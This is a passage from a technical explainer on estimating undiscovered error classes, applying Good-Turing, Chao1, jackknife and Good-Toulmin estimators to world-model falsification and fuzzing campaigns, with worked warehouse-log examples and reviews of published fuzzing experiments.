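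By this rule the engineers should use the normal interval and report an estimate of 0.12%, with an approximate range of 0.02% to 0.22%. If they need an upper limit that doesn't depend on an approximation, it is 0.67%. These intervals account only for random variation in which tests were drawn. When the engineers regrouped the same failures, the estimate moved to 0.36% by aisle and 0.02% by kind of error alone, a wider spread than the normal interval covers.

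### Why no estimator is accurate for every distribution

For small probabilities, an estimate's relative error (whether it is within, say, 10% of the true value) matters more than its absolute error (whether it is within 0.1 percentage points). The discovery probability shrinks towards zero as testing continues, so, as Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out, always estimating zero would eventually make the absolute error as small as desired.

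Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can reach a given relative accuracy for every distribution, however many tests it uses. Any formula that replaced Good-Turing would therefore also fail for some distributions.

Their construction translates into an endless series of pairs of error classes, where each pair has half the combined chance of the pair before it. Within a pair, one class is three times as common as the other, but nobody knows which. Suppose the log contains every class from the earlier pairs, one class from the newest pair, and nothing rarer. If the newest pair has a combined chance of 1 unit, all the rarer pairs together also have 1 unit. The missing class in the newest pair has either 0.75 or 0.25 units, so the discovery probability is either 1.75 or 1.25 units. The same log can arise in both cases. Any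 formula gives the same answer for the same log, so in one of the two cases it must be off by at least a sixth of the true value.

More testing does not help, because the same ambiguity comes back with the next pair. Mossel and Ohannessian show that it occurs with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 at an endless series of sample sizes, each double the last. This probability is small, but they did not seriously try to find the largest one. They rule out a universal guarantee, but an estimate for an ordinary log may still be good. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) reach the same conclusion with a shorter Bayesian proof in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*.

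The Good-Turing estimate can have a large relative error when the distribution has a light tail, meaning that the probabilities of the rarer classes fall so fast that, at any time, only a few classes are expected to have appeared about once. The log then has few singletons, and their number varies a lot relative to its mean. Ben-Hamou and colleagues cite a result that, for certain geometric distributions, the probability that the estimate is zero does not approach zero as the sample grows, although the true value is always positive. With heavy tails, such as power laws, new singletons keep arriving as testing continues, and the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1. Ayed and colleagues show that for power laws no estimator can converge at a faster rate than Good-Turing.

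The engineers can roughly estimate the relative accuracy without knowing which kind of tail their errors have. Dividing the standard deviation by the estimate gives √(f1 + 2 × f2)/f1, which is 4.9/12, or 41%. If there are half as many doubletons as singletons, as in this log, an accuracy of 10% requires about 200 singletons. The number of rollouts cancels out, so running more improves the relative accuracy only if it increases the number of singletons, which it won't in a search that is running out of errors. In Böhme's fuzzing of libjpeg-turbo, the estimate became less certain in relative terms when the number of singletons fell from 447 to 95.

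Very small samples are a more extreme case. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times and the answers fall into six groups, three of them singletons. Good-Turing puts the chance of a new answer at 20%, close to the true value of 21% chosen for the example, but one more singleton would have raised the estimate to 27%. The paper's remedy moves the estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when singletons make up more of the probability seen so far. In the example, it changes the estimate from 20% to 20.4%. On artificial data it did about as well as plain Good-Turing overall, so it doesn't solve the bigger problem that 15 tests contain little information.

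### What to report when there are no singletons

If the engineers keep testing until every class in the log has appeared at least twice, f1 and the Good-Turing estimate are both zero. The engineers should not report zero, because very rare classes may still be undiscovered.

If there are no singletons or doubletons, the normal interval shrinks to the single point zero. The Poisson interval still has an upper limit of 3.7/n when f1 is zero, because a Poisson variable with a mean of 3.7 comes out as zero only 2.5% of the time. After 10,000 rollouts with no singletons, the engineers can report that the chance of a new class is probably below 0.04% per rollout. After 64 tests, the limit that Shi and colleagues set for each of their searches, they could say only that it is probably below 6%.

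Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, take the simpler approach of setting f1 to 1 whenever it is zero, which gives an estimate of 1/n, or 0.01% for the warehouse. This is convenient when a program has to compute the estimate continuously and compare it with a threshold, but the estimate has no interval, so an upper limit is better in a written assessment. The engineers should also check that their classes are not too coarse.

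### When one test shows many classes at once

So far each rollout has shown at most one error class. Fuzzers usually record the pieces of code that each test reaches, which a tester who has found no bugs can still count. One test may reach hundreds of them. The residual risk, the discovery probability and the coverage rate are equal in the warehouse log, but they differ when one test can show many classes. The discovery probability now covers new code as well as new bugs, and the coverage rate is the expected number of new classes in the next test.

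The residual risk is at most the discovery probability, which is at most the coverage rate. A test that triggers a new bug shows a new class, so the residual risk cannot exceed the discovery probability. A test that shows anything new shows at least one new class, so the discovery probability cannot exceed the coverage rate. When tests can show several classes, f1/n estimates the coverage rate. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives an interval for this case that holds at any sample size and can be computed from only the numbers of classes seen, singletons and doubletons.

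The tester can then stop when f1/n falls below an acceptable level of risk, knowing that the true risk is probably lower. The first step of the chain is a weak point, though, because it counts the bug itself as a class. If no bug has turned up, every singleton in the log is a piece of code, and a rare bug in code that the tests run constantly adds nothing to f1.

The second step can be very loose. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program that has two main branches. Nearly all inputs take the right branch, with paths of 20 to 30 code elements, while the left branch has paths of about 1,000. These are the counts as testing proceeds.

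| Tests run | Singletons | f1/n | Tests containing a singleton | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 189 | 1,019 | 5.39 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

The 100th test is the first to enter the left branch. It adds about 1,000 singletons and raises f1/n from 0.04 to over 10, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is still above 5 after 89 more tests. Then a second input takes the left branch, shares part of the earlier path, and increases the number of singletons further.

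The solution is to count tests instead of classes, dividing the number of tests that contain at least one singleton by the total number of tests. This follows from leaving out one test at a time, because the left-out test would have shown something new exactly when it contains a class that no other test has. The 100th test therefore counts once, however many new elements it reaches, and the estimate moves from 0.02 to 0.03.

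Ma and Chao devised the formula for Chinese poems of four seven-character lines, where several rare characters often appear in the same line. Lee and Böhme made it practical for fuzzing. A simple implementation would have to store what every test covered, but they show that tracking which current singletons were covered by the same test is enough. They also prove that the fuzzer can skip some of the code elements (43% on average) without changing the estimate.

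World-model engineers need this estimator if they record every error in a rollout, not just the earliest. If two of the twelve warehouse singletons came from the same rollout, the estimated chance that the next rollout shows a new error would be 11/10,000, while f1/n would still be 12/10,000. The difference is small because each test finds so few classes. It would be large if the engineers counted something finer, such as every region of the warehouse floor that a plan passes through.

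### Tests on real programs

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimators on eight programs. They used the fuzzer AFL++ but switched off its guidance, the feature that steers it towards inputs that reached new code, so that the tests would be independent draws from one distribution. They ran each program 20 times for 48 hours and made estimates during the first 24 hours. To find the true discovery probability after n tests, they counted how many of the next n tests covered code that the first n had not.

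The table gives the average errors over the campaign. A relative error of 1 means the estimate was off by an amount equal to the true value.

| Program | True chance of new code, per million tests | Relative error, Good-Turing | Relative error, Lee and Böhme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 101 | 8.50 | 0.14 |
| Freetype2 | 54 | 3.85 | 0.20 |
| Libxml2 | 295 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Libjpeg | 2.3 | 2.09 | 0.46 |
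| Zlib | 0.36 | 2.55 | 1.48 |
| Libpcap | 0.028 | 15.87 | 4.71 |
| Jsoncpp | 0.19 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| Libpng | 1.8 | 1.62 | 1.10 |

Their estimator did better on all eight programs. The gain was largest on those whose tests run through long stretches of code, where one test often produces several singletons. After 24 hours of one run on Freetype2, there were 425 singletons in 59 tests, and 58 of the following tests covered something new. After six hours of a run on Libpng, there were nine singletons in nine different tests, so the two estimates were identical, and only one of the following tests covered anything new. Counting tests instead of singletons corrects for several coming from the same test, but the estimate is still subject to chance when there are only a few singletons. Libpcap was the hardest case for both methods because discoveries were rare.

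They also compared when a tester would stop. For Sqlite3, the chance that the next test covers new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. Their estimator reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and Good-Turing after 355.9. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the right time to stop was 328.5 minutes. Their estimator stopped at 348.2 minutes, while Good-Turing never reached the threshold within 24 hours in any of the 20 runs. For Libpcap, with a threshold of 1 in 100 million, the right time was 1.6 minutes, but both estimators stopped far too late, theirs at 567 minutes and Good-Turing at 781.

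These experiments measure the chance of covering new code. Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the residual risk calculated from actual bugs, in four programs where unguided fuzzing finds some within 24 hours. The runs found between four and six distinct crashes on average.

| Program | Relative error, Good-Turing | Relative error, Lee and Böhme |
|---|---|---|
| Assimp | 1,091 | 53 |
| File | 124 | 39 |
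| Harfbuzz | 3,557 | 348 |
| Libxml2 | 1,190 | 108 |

Both methods overestimated the risk, Good-Turing by factors of about a hundred to several thousand and Lee and Böhme's method by about 40 to 350. Lee and Böhme describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, but it is between 3 and 20 times according to the averages in their table. The remaining overestimate is mostly due to the difference between finding new code and finding new bugs. Most new code is harmless, so a better estimate of the discovery probability would not remove it. These factors are rough because there were only five runs per program and a few bugs in each.

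An overestimate of this kind is safe, but a tester who waits for it to fall will run far more tests than necessary. The warehouse engineers avoid most of the overestimate by counting errors directly. If they had found no failures and counted new situations instead, they would also overestimate, possibly by as much. Lee and Böhme's estimates were much less accurate for guided fuzzing, where the sampling distribution changes during the run.

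## Estimating how many errors remain and how many a longer search would find

The Good-Turing estimate of 0.12% is not enough to determine how many errors the sampler missed. Chao1, which gave the numbers of hidden classes when the engineers regrouped their failures, also uses the number of doubletons (classes seen exactly twice), because very rare errors hardly ever produce any.

### Where Chao1 comes from

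Let λ be the number of times a given class should turn up in the log on average, which is its chance per rollout multiplied by 10,000. For a rare class, the probabilities are:

- never: e^(−λ);
- exactly once: λ × e^(−λ);
- exactly twice: (λ²/2) × e^(−λ).

Each class is therefore λ times as likely to appear once as to stay hidden, and λ²/2 times as likely to appear twice. Write f0 for the number of hidden classes. Adding up over all classes, and treating the counts as averages over many repeated searches, gives two equations:

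f1 / f0 = the average of λ over the hidden classes

2 × f2 / f0 = the average of λ² over the hidden classes

The average of some squares is never less than the square of the average, which is a special case of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. (The numbers 1 and 3 have an average of 2, whose square is 4, but their squares have an average of 5.) So 2 × f2 / f0 is at least (f1 / f0)², and rearranging gives

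f0 ≥ f1² / (2 × f2).

An exact calculation, without the approximation for rare classes, multiplies the right-hand side by (n − 1)/n, which makes no difference at 10,000 rollouts.

For the warehouse log, the formula gives 144/12, or 12 hidden classes, for a total of 52. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if all the classes are equally common. In that case, each class would have a chance of 1 in 10,000, and a log with 12 classes seen once would have about two seen three times and probably none seen six or more times. The warehouse log has four classes seen three times and thirteen seen six or more times. Its classes clearly differ in how common they are, so the true number of hidden classes is probably higher than 12.

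The log puts no upper limit on the total number of errors. If the world model had another 1,000 errors, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in a given rollout, there would be a 99% chance that none of them appeared in 10,000 rollouts. This is why Anne Chao, the statistician who proposed the estimator in 1984, thought it unreasonable to give a single figure for the total and offered a lower bound instead, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) recount in *Reachable Coverage*.

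The Chao1 lower bound can be far below the true number. In the example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, the 15 language-model answers include three singletons and two doubletons, so Chao1 gives 9/4, or 2.25 hidden answers. There are actually 21, each with a 1% chance. Both doubletons were answers with a chance of 5% or 10%, which made the hidden answers look more common, and therefore fewer, than they were.

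### How much chance affects it

The inequality holds for average counts, and the counts in a single log can differ from the average by chance. If two of the warehouse's six doubletons had appeared once more, f2 would be 4 and the estimate would be 18. The formula that ecologists normally use for the uncertainty gives a standard deviation of about 9 and a 95% interval from about 3 to 45 hidden classes. That interval covers only chance variation in the counts, so it does not account for the thousand errors with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing.

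Dividing by a small f2 also makes the estimate too high on average, and the estimate can't be computed when f2 is zero. A bias-corrected form, f1 × (f1 − 1) / (2 × (f2 + 1)), fixes both problems and gives 132/14, or 9.4, for the warehouse. Several other estimators use the same counts. The first-order jackknife uses the fact that removing one random rollout from the log loses f1/n classes on average. If the number of missing classes is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, this means about f1 classes are missing.

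| Estimator | Hidden classes | Warehouse log |
|---|---|---|
| Chao1 | f1² / (2 × f2) | 12 |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | f1 × (f1 − 1) / (2 × (f2 + 1)) | 9.4 |
| Improved Chao | Chao1 plus a term computed from f1 to f4 | 14.7 |
| First-order jackknife | f1 | 12 |
| Second-order jackknife | 2 × f1 − f2 | 18 |

The estimates range from 9 to 18, and chance alone would make any one of them vary more than that, so the engineers gain little by choosing between them. They can report that the sampler probably missed at least a dozen error classes, with a wide margin of error.

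Böhme suggests measuring a campaign's progress by dividing the number of classes found by the estimated total. For the warehouse this is 40/52, or 77%. Based on the same log, about 4% of future failures should be of a new class, so about 96% should belong to a known one. The 96% is much more reliable, because adding a thousand extremely rare errors would barely change it but would lower the 77% to 4%.

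### When one test can show several classes

The reasoning behind Chao1 still works if one test can show many classes, because it adds up the chances of each class separately, whether or not classes tend to appear together. The version for such tests, Chao2, uses the same formula, with f1 as the number of classes that occurred in exactly one test and f2 as the number that occurred in exactly two. Chao2 is the appropriate version when engineers record every error in a rollout, not just the earliest.

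However, the estimate becomes much noisier, because singletons now arrive in groups. In Lee and Böhme's imaginary program, a single input raised the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. If the program then had ten doubletons, the Chao2 estimate of hidden code elements would be about 52,000, although a path through the newly opened branch has only about 1,000 elements.

### Predicting what a longer search would find

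If the engineers are deciding whether to run another 5,000 rollouts, they need to know how many new error classes those rollouts would find, and they may not need to know the total. In 1956, Good and G. H. Toulmin showed how to estimate the number of new classes.

Suppose the new search has t times as many rollouts as the old one. A class is new in the second search if it was missing from the first, which has probability e^(−λ), and appears in the second, which has probability 1 − e^(−λt). Written as a power series, the second probability is

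λt − (λt)²/2 + (λt)³/6 − …

Multiplying the series by e^(−λ) turns its first term into t times the chance that the class appeared exactly once in the first search, its second into t² times the chance that it appeared exactly twice, and so on. Adding up over all classes therefore gives a formula that uses only the log:

new classes = t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − t⁴ × f4 + …

For a single further rollout, t is 1/n and the formula reduces to the Good-Turing estimate. For 5,000 more rollouts, t is 0.5 and the formula gives 6 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.19 + 0.06, or about 4.9. The thirteen classes seen six times or more can change this by at most 0.2. The engineers should expect about five new classes, give or take three.

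For 10,000 more rollouts, t is 1 and the first five terms sum to 12 − 6 + 4 − 3 + 2 = 9. Each of the other thirteen classes then adds or subtracts 1, depending on whether it appeared an odd or an even number of times. Whether a common error turned up 18 or 19 times has nothing to do with undiscovered errors, so these terms are noise. The prediction is now typically off by about seven classes.

The series gives no usable estimate for 30,000 more rollouts, three times as many as in the log. Its terms are 36, −54, 108, −243 and 486, so the running total is 36, −18, 90, −153 and 333. A class seen 20 times would contribute −3.5 billion. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that the formula is unbiased for a new sample of any size, but that its variance grows rapidly once the new sample is as large as the old one. The estimate from a single log can therefore be far from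 the true value.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) gives estimators that can use a search of n rollouts to predict how many new errors another t × n rollouts would find. They work for t up to a multiple of log n, and the paper proves that no estimator's range can grow faster than that. Squaring the size of the original search, from 10,000 rollouts to 100 million, therefore only doubles the range of t.

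Their estimators smooth the Good-Toulmin series by giving later terms less weight. One common choice of weights for t = 3 is 0.92, 0.66, 0.32, 0.09 and 0.01, which makes the terms 33, −36, 34, −21 and 5, for a sum of about 15. This is a plausible number of new classes, but chance variation in the counts gives it a standard deviation of about 28. The theorem still holds, because it measures the error as a share of the new samples, and 28 classes are only 0.1% of 30,000 rollouts. The guarantee is useful when a large share of the observations are new types, as with words in a book, but in a log where only 12 of 10,000 rollouts are singletons, it allows errors larger than the answer.

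Collecting more data first does not help much either. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that when the new sample is r times as large as the old sample of n tests, with r above 1, the smallest achievable worst-case mean squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(r+1)). For r = 3, halving the worst-case root-mean-square error therefore takes about 16 times as many tests.

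### Long predictions depend on the assumed tail

Longer predictions are possible if the engineers assume something about how common the undiscovered errors are. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, argue for doing so, because methods that have to work for every distribution can perform badly on realistic ones. They review a model called the Pitman-Yor process. After n observations in k classes, it puts the chance that the next observation belongs to a new class at

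(θ + k × α) / (θ + n),

where α sets how heavy the tail is, from geometric at zero to an ever heavier power law.

The warehouse log has 300 failures in 40 classes. Setting α to 0.3, the share of classes that are singletons, and θ to zero gives a 12/300, or 4%, chance that the next failure belongs to a new class, which matches the Good-Turing estimate. The number of classes then grows in proportion to the number of failures raised to the power 0.3. The table compares this model with the Good-Toulmin formula and with the assumption behind Chao1, that there are 12 hidden classes, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000.

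| Further rollouts | Good-Toulmin | 12 equally common hidden classes | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | about 9 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 30,000 | unusable | 11.4 | 21 |
| 990,000 | unusable | 12 | 119 |

The assumed tail hardly affects predictions for up to 10,000 further rollouts. The predictions differ by a factor of two at 30,000 and by a factor of ten at about a million. Balocchi and colleagues prove that a large enough sample can estimate α accurately, but no sample is large enough to do the same for θ. Here, 40 classes are too few to estimate even α accurately. The engineers can defend a prediction for a search 1.5 or 2 times as long as the original, but a prediction for one 100 times as long mostly reflects the tail they assumed.

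### Fitting a curve to the discoveries

Software engineers were predicting undiscovered faults before anyone applied ecology to fuzzing. They plotted the number of faults found against testing time, fitted a curve and read off the level where it flattened. In the best-known model of this kind, which Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979, the expected number of faults found by time t is

a × (1 − e^(−bt)).

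Here a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which testing finds each one. The formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, so the number remaining declines exponentially.

Real errors vary greatly in how easy they are to find, and a discovery curve can't show whether the rare ones number in the hundreds or the thousands. For example, suppose two world models each have 30 common error classes, and each class has a 1 in 500 chance of turning up in a given sample. Model A also has 100 rare classes with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, while model B also has 1,000 rare classes with a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 each. These are the average numbers of classes that a random sampler would find.

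| Rollouts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| 5,000 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| 100,000 | 93 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 130 | 662 |
| Total | 130 | 1,030 |

After 10,000 rollouts, the curves for models A and B are half a class apart, while each varies by about three classes by chance. A Goel-Okumoto curve through the points at 5,000 and 10,000 rollouts levels off at 40 classes for model A and 41 for model B, but it misses the early points so badly that a careful engineer would reject it. A more flexible curve could fit every point, but it still couldn't distinguish the models, because their data are practically identical.

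Chao1 can't separate them either. Both models would typically produce nine or ten singletons and no doubletons, for which the bias-corrected formula gives 36 or 45 hidden classes. The true numbers are about 90 and 990. Chao1 still does better than the fitted curve, because its estimates show that many rare errors remain and are valid lower bounds.

### A worst-case bound on the remaining failure rate

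In 1996, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield asked how high the failure rate could be after T tests if a program started with N faults of unknown size and testers repaired each one when they found it.

Consider one fault that causes a failure with probability p per test. All T tests miss it with a probability of about e^(−pT), so on average it contributes p × e^(−pT) to the failure rate after testing. This contribution is small for a common fault, which testing has almost certainly found, and also for a very rare one, which hardly ever causes a failure. Setting the derivative, (1 − pT) × e^(−pT), to zero shows that the worst fault has p = 1/T, and that it contributes 1/(eT). With N faults, the expected failure rate is at most

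N / (eT).

The warehouse engineers have not repaired anything yet, but the same sum gives the chance that the next rollout shows an undiscovered class. With N = 52 and T = 10,000, this chance is at most 52/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.19%. The Good-Turing estimate of 0.12% is consistent with this bound. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 191,000 rollouts in total.

The bound requires no assumption about how common the faults are, but it does require N. The 52 comes from Chao1, which is a lower bound on the total. If the world model had 1,030 error classes, like model B, the bound would be 3.8%. For ordinary software, engineers can take N from the typical number of faults per thousand lines of code, but a learned world model has no comparable figure. The 0.19% is therefore guaranteed only on average, and only if there are no more than 52 classes. It also applies only to rollouts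 from the same sampling distribution, because the proof assumes that testing and use hit each fault with the same probability.

### How the estimators performed in fuzzing

Fuzzing campaigns are the best available test of these estimators, because they run long enough to check early predictions against later discoveries. Liyanage and colleagues estimated how many stretches of code (basic blocks) a fuzzer can reach in total. In week-long campaigns on 32 programs, with 11 fuzzers and over a century of computing time in total, coverage visibly leveled off in only one program, so the true total is hard to know. In most of the others, coverage rose in a straight line against the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in testing time added about the same amount of new code.

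They therefore began with five small programs, of 63 to 228 basic blocks, which a fuzzer can exhaust in under a million inputs. In more than 990 runs per program, seven estimators behaved alike. Their estimates were too low at first, and in two of the programs they stayed too low for most of the campaign, until the fuzzer got past an obstacle. When the fuzzer had run between 1% and 10% of the tests it needed to reach everything, the estimates were too high and varied most from run to run. Later, all but one of the estimators were within 15% of the truth on average, and they kept improving. The jackknives did best and the improved Chao estimator did worst.

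Liyanage and colleagues then ran 30 week-long AFL++ campaigns on each of six real programs. The table gives averages from some of these campaigns, with each estimate next to the coverage the fuzzer reached after a week.

| Program | Time of estimate | Blocks covered by then | Chao2 estimate of total | Jackknife estimate of total | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jasper | 15 minutes | 3,560 | 11,213 | 3,831 | 4,584 |
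| jsoncpp | 3 hours | 1,095 | 1,095 | 1,095 | 1,124 |
| ffmpeg | 1 day | 15,296 | 17,237 | 15,362 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 1 day | 6,294 | 6,836 | 6,439 | 7,204 |
| readelf | 1 day | 2,716 | 3,105 | 2,871 | 3,056 |

For jsoncpp, all seven estimators indicated after three hours that nothing was left to find, and the fuzzer then found 29 more blocks. Liyanage and colleagues call such results false peaks, after the point on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit, and conclude that the estimators are too low. Their table supports this for most programs but not for jasper, where the early Chao2 estimate was more than twice what the fuzzer had reached after a week. (The fuzzer had by then nearly stopped finding new blocks in jasper, so the week's total is probably close to the truth.)

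In a third experiment they treated the data from each real program as a complete population and drew independent samples from it, so that the total was known and the fuzzer's learning had no effect. The estimates were still badly wrong until the sample reached about a tenth of the size needed to see everything, after which they came within 3%. If full coverage takes 30 days, an accurate estimate is therefore available after about three, but someone who doesn't know the total can't tell when that point has been reached.

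Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, describe the opposite fault, noting that existing estimators often come out too high. Both descriptions can be correct, because the direction of the error depends on when the estimate is made and what it is compared with:

- Code behind an obstacle that no input has passed leaves no singletons, so an estimate made before the breakthrough is too low.
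- The first input to get through adds a large group of singletons at once, and f1² then sends Chao2 far above the truth. The jackknife adds f1 without squaring it, which may be why it overshoots less.
- A study that compares estimates with later coverage can show that an estimate was too low as soon as the fuzzer passes it. It can rarely show that one was too high, because the fuzzer might have found more with more time.

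Coverage feedback, which makes a fuzzer's later inputs depend on its earlier discoveries, is another suspected cause of low estimates. It cannot be the only one, since the estimates also failed early in the samples that Liyanage and colleagues drew independently.

The warehouse engineers sample plans at random and count one error per rollout, so they avoid the large groups of singletons. Their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. For example, it could miss errors that occur only after a rare turn into a narrow aisle that no sampled plan has taken.

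Attanayake and colleagues tested whether a better model of the class frequencies would improve the estimates. They fitted six distributions, from the Poisson to the Zipf-Mandelbrot (a power law with an adjustment for the most common classes), to data from seven programs. Zipf-Mandelbrot fitted best by every criterion, but its estimates of the total were no more accurate than those of estimators like Chao's that assume no particular distribution. A possible reason, illustrated by Models A and B, is that the fit depends on the classes the search has found, and two distributions can agree on all of those while differing by hundreds in the number of classes it has not found.

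Two further tests exist only as plans, which Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) published in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* before collecting data. The first would generate 100 large programs whose reachable code is known by construction, and check whether the true total falls inside the 90% intervals of twelve estimators. The second is for real programs, where the total is unknown. It would change the unit that counts as one test, for example from 15 minutes of fuzzing to 60, and the estimate should stay about the same. The warehouse engineers can try this by merging their existing rollouts into batches of ten and computing Chao2 on the batches. The estimate will hardly change if failures are independent, so a clear change probably means that failures of the same class are occurring in bunches.

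The other plan concerns a stopping rule. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the claim that once f2 has caught up with f1, the number of hidden classes is no larger than f1. This is easy to prove if all classes are equally common, because f1 = f2 then means that λ is 2 and f0 is half of f1. The claim fails badly for some mixtures. If model B had 136 more classes that each appeared four times on average, f1 and f2 would both be about 20 after 10,000 rollouts, with about 990 classes still hidden. The researchers accept that such cases exist and expect them to be rare in real programs. The warehouse log has 12 singletons and 6 doubletons, so the rule does not yet apply to it.

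### Discovery curves for language models

Some evidence from language models suggests that AI failures fall into a small number of recurring kinds, which would make the total easier to estimate. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) collects published catalogues of such failures. One sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In a catalogue of coding errors, two types account for 86% of the failures of 14 models on a standard test. Catalogues based on roughly 10,000 to 300,000 failures generally have between 8 and 20 categories.

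From this they propose that, within one fixed application, the number of known failure types grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined, up to some ceiling. With their more cautious setting, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. They call this a postulate and point out that the number of types normally grows as a power law when a few types are very common and many are rare, as with words in a text. Examining ten times as many failures would roughly triple the number of known types under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, but would add only about four types under their logarithmic rule.

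The catalogues are not enough to choose between the two. Each provides a single data point, the final number of categories, and people chose those categories. A researcher who wants a readable list will probably end up with 10 or 20 entries however many failures there are. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and say the missing test is to count how many types appear in samples of increasing size from one fixed application.

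Where researchers have plotted such curves, the result depended on the grouping rule. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) counts units of ordinary text that language models write, such as items in a scoring rubric, rather than failures, and groups them by the words they share. With a fine grouping, nearly every unit formed its own class, and the chance that the next one would be new stayed close to 1, so the curve never began to flatten. For data like these, f2 is almost zero, and both Chao1 and the Good-Toulmin formula indicate little more than that the search has barely started. The same would happen with world-model failures if engineers grouped them finely enough.

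## Correcting for a search that learns and a model that is repaired

The warehouse sampler draws from the same distribution whatever it finds, as Good-Turing and the other estimators require, but few engineers would test a model that takes a lot of compute to run that way for long. A guided falsifier changes its sampling distribution in response to its results, which lets it find severe errors in fewer rollouts, as GP-UCB and BasinLens did in PushT. Engineers also change which errors the world model has whenever they repair it.

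### How guidance changes the probabilities

A greybox fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds, and makes new inputs by randomly altering them. It tracks which parts of the program each input reaches and saves any altered input that reaches new code as another seed. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, contrasts this with a blackbox fuzzer, which alters the same seeds throughout and so draws inputs from a fixed distribution.

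Suppose a program rejects any file without a valid header, and random alterations produce a valid one once in a million tries. After the fuzzer saves a file with a valid header as a seed, many of the inputs it makes from that seed keep the header and reach the code behind the check. A bug there may then be 100,000 times as likely to turn up as before. Adaptive bias is the error that such a change causes in an estimate.

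Including old tests then makes the estimate too low. Suppose the log holds a million inputs and no singletons when the fuzzer gets past the header check, and the next 1,000 inputs bring 50 new classes, seen once each. Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next input reveals a new class as 50/1,001,000, or about 0.005%, although about 5% of the last 1,000 inputs did so.

Böhme recognized the problem in 2018 and examined the effect of AFL's guidance in his study. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the blackbox estimators substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns. When the estimated risk reaches the acceptable level, the campaign may need to run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk does.

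The falsifiers that engineers use on world models adapt in other ways:

- Bayesian optimization, the family that includes GP-UCB, picks each input from a model of the earlier scores.
- The cross-entropy method draws a batch of inputs, keeps the few with the largest prediction errors, fits a new sampling distribution to those and draws the next batch from it.
- Gradient search changes one input in small steps, each in the direction that increases the prediction error fastest.

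All of these tend to concentrate on failures they have already found. Some also never run the same input twice. That alone does not harm f1, but steering away from similar inputs does.

### One world model, three different logs

Suppose the warehouse world model has 52 error classes, of which a falsifier has found 40 in about 10,000 rollouts. The next random rollout has a 0.12% chance of showing one of the other 12. The table compares three falsifiers that differ only in what they do after they first find a class.

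| After the first sighting of a class, the falsifier | f1 | f2 | Good-Turing estimate | Hidden classes (bias-corrected Chao1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues to sample at random | 12 | 6 | 0.12% | 9 |
| runs five small variations of the failing plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| avoids that kind of plan from then on | 40 | 0 | 0.4% | 780 |

All three falsifiers missed the same 12 classes, but their logs give different impressions of how complete the search is. The falsifier that runs variations uses 200 extra rollouts, and if they all fail in the same way as the original, every class has at least six sightings and the log looks complete. The falsifier that avoids known failures sees every class exactly once, so its log looks as if the search had barely begun.

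Both kinds of guidance are useful, since variations show how far a failure extends and avoiding duplicates saves simulator time. Many falsifiers do some of each. The cross-entropy method mostly produces variations, while some forms of Bayesian optimization penalize inputs close to earlier ones. Engineers therefore can't correct f1 by a standard factor, or even tell whether it is too high or too low, unless they know how the falsifier chose its inputs.

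### The reset and mean local estimators

Böhme and his colleagues proposed two corrections, which Lee and Böhme restate. Both corrections use the fact that a greybox fuzzer's distribution changes only when it adds a seed, so a guided campaign is a series of short blackbox campaigns.

The reset estimator ignores everything before a recent seed:

reset estimate = f1(α) / n.

Here f1(α) is the number of classes that occur in exactly one of the tests run since the fuzzer added its α-th most recent seed. When α = 1, this includes only the tests run since the fuzzer added its newest seed.

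The formula counts singletons only in the recent window, but Lee and Böhme define n as the number of tests in the whole campaign. In the header example, a window covering the last 1,000 inputs would therefore leave the estimate at 50/1,001,000. Dividing by the 1,000 tests in the window would give 5%, but that can be too high, because a class that is new to the window may be one the fuzzer saw many times earlier.

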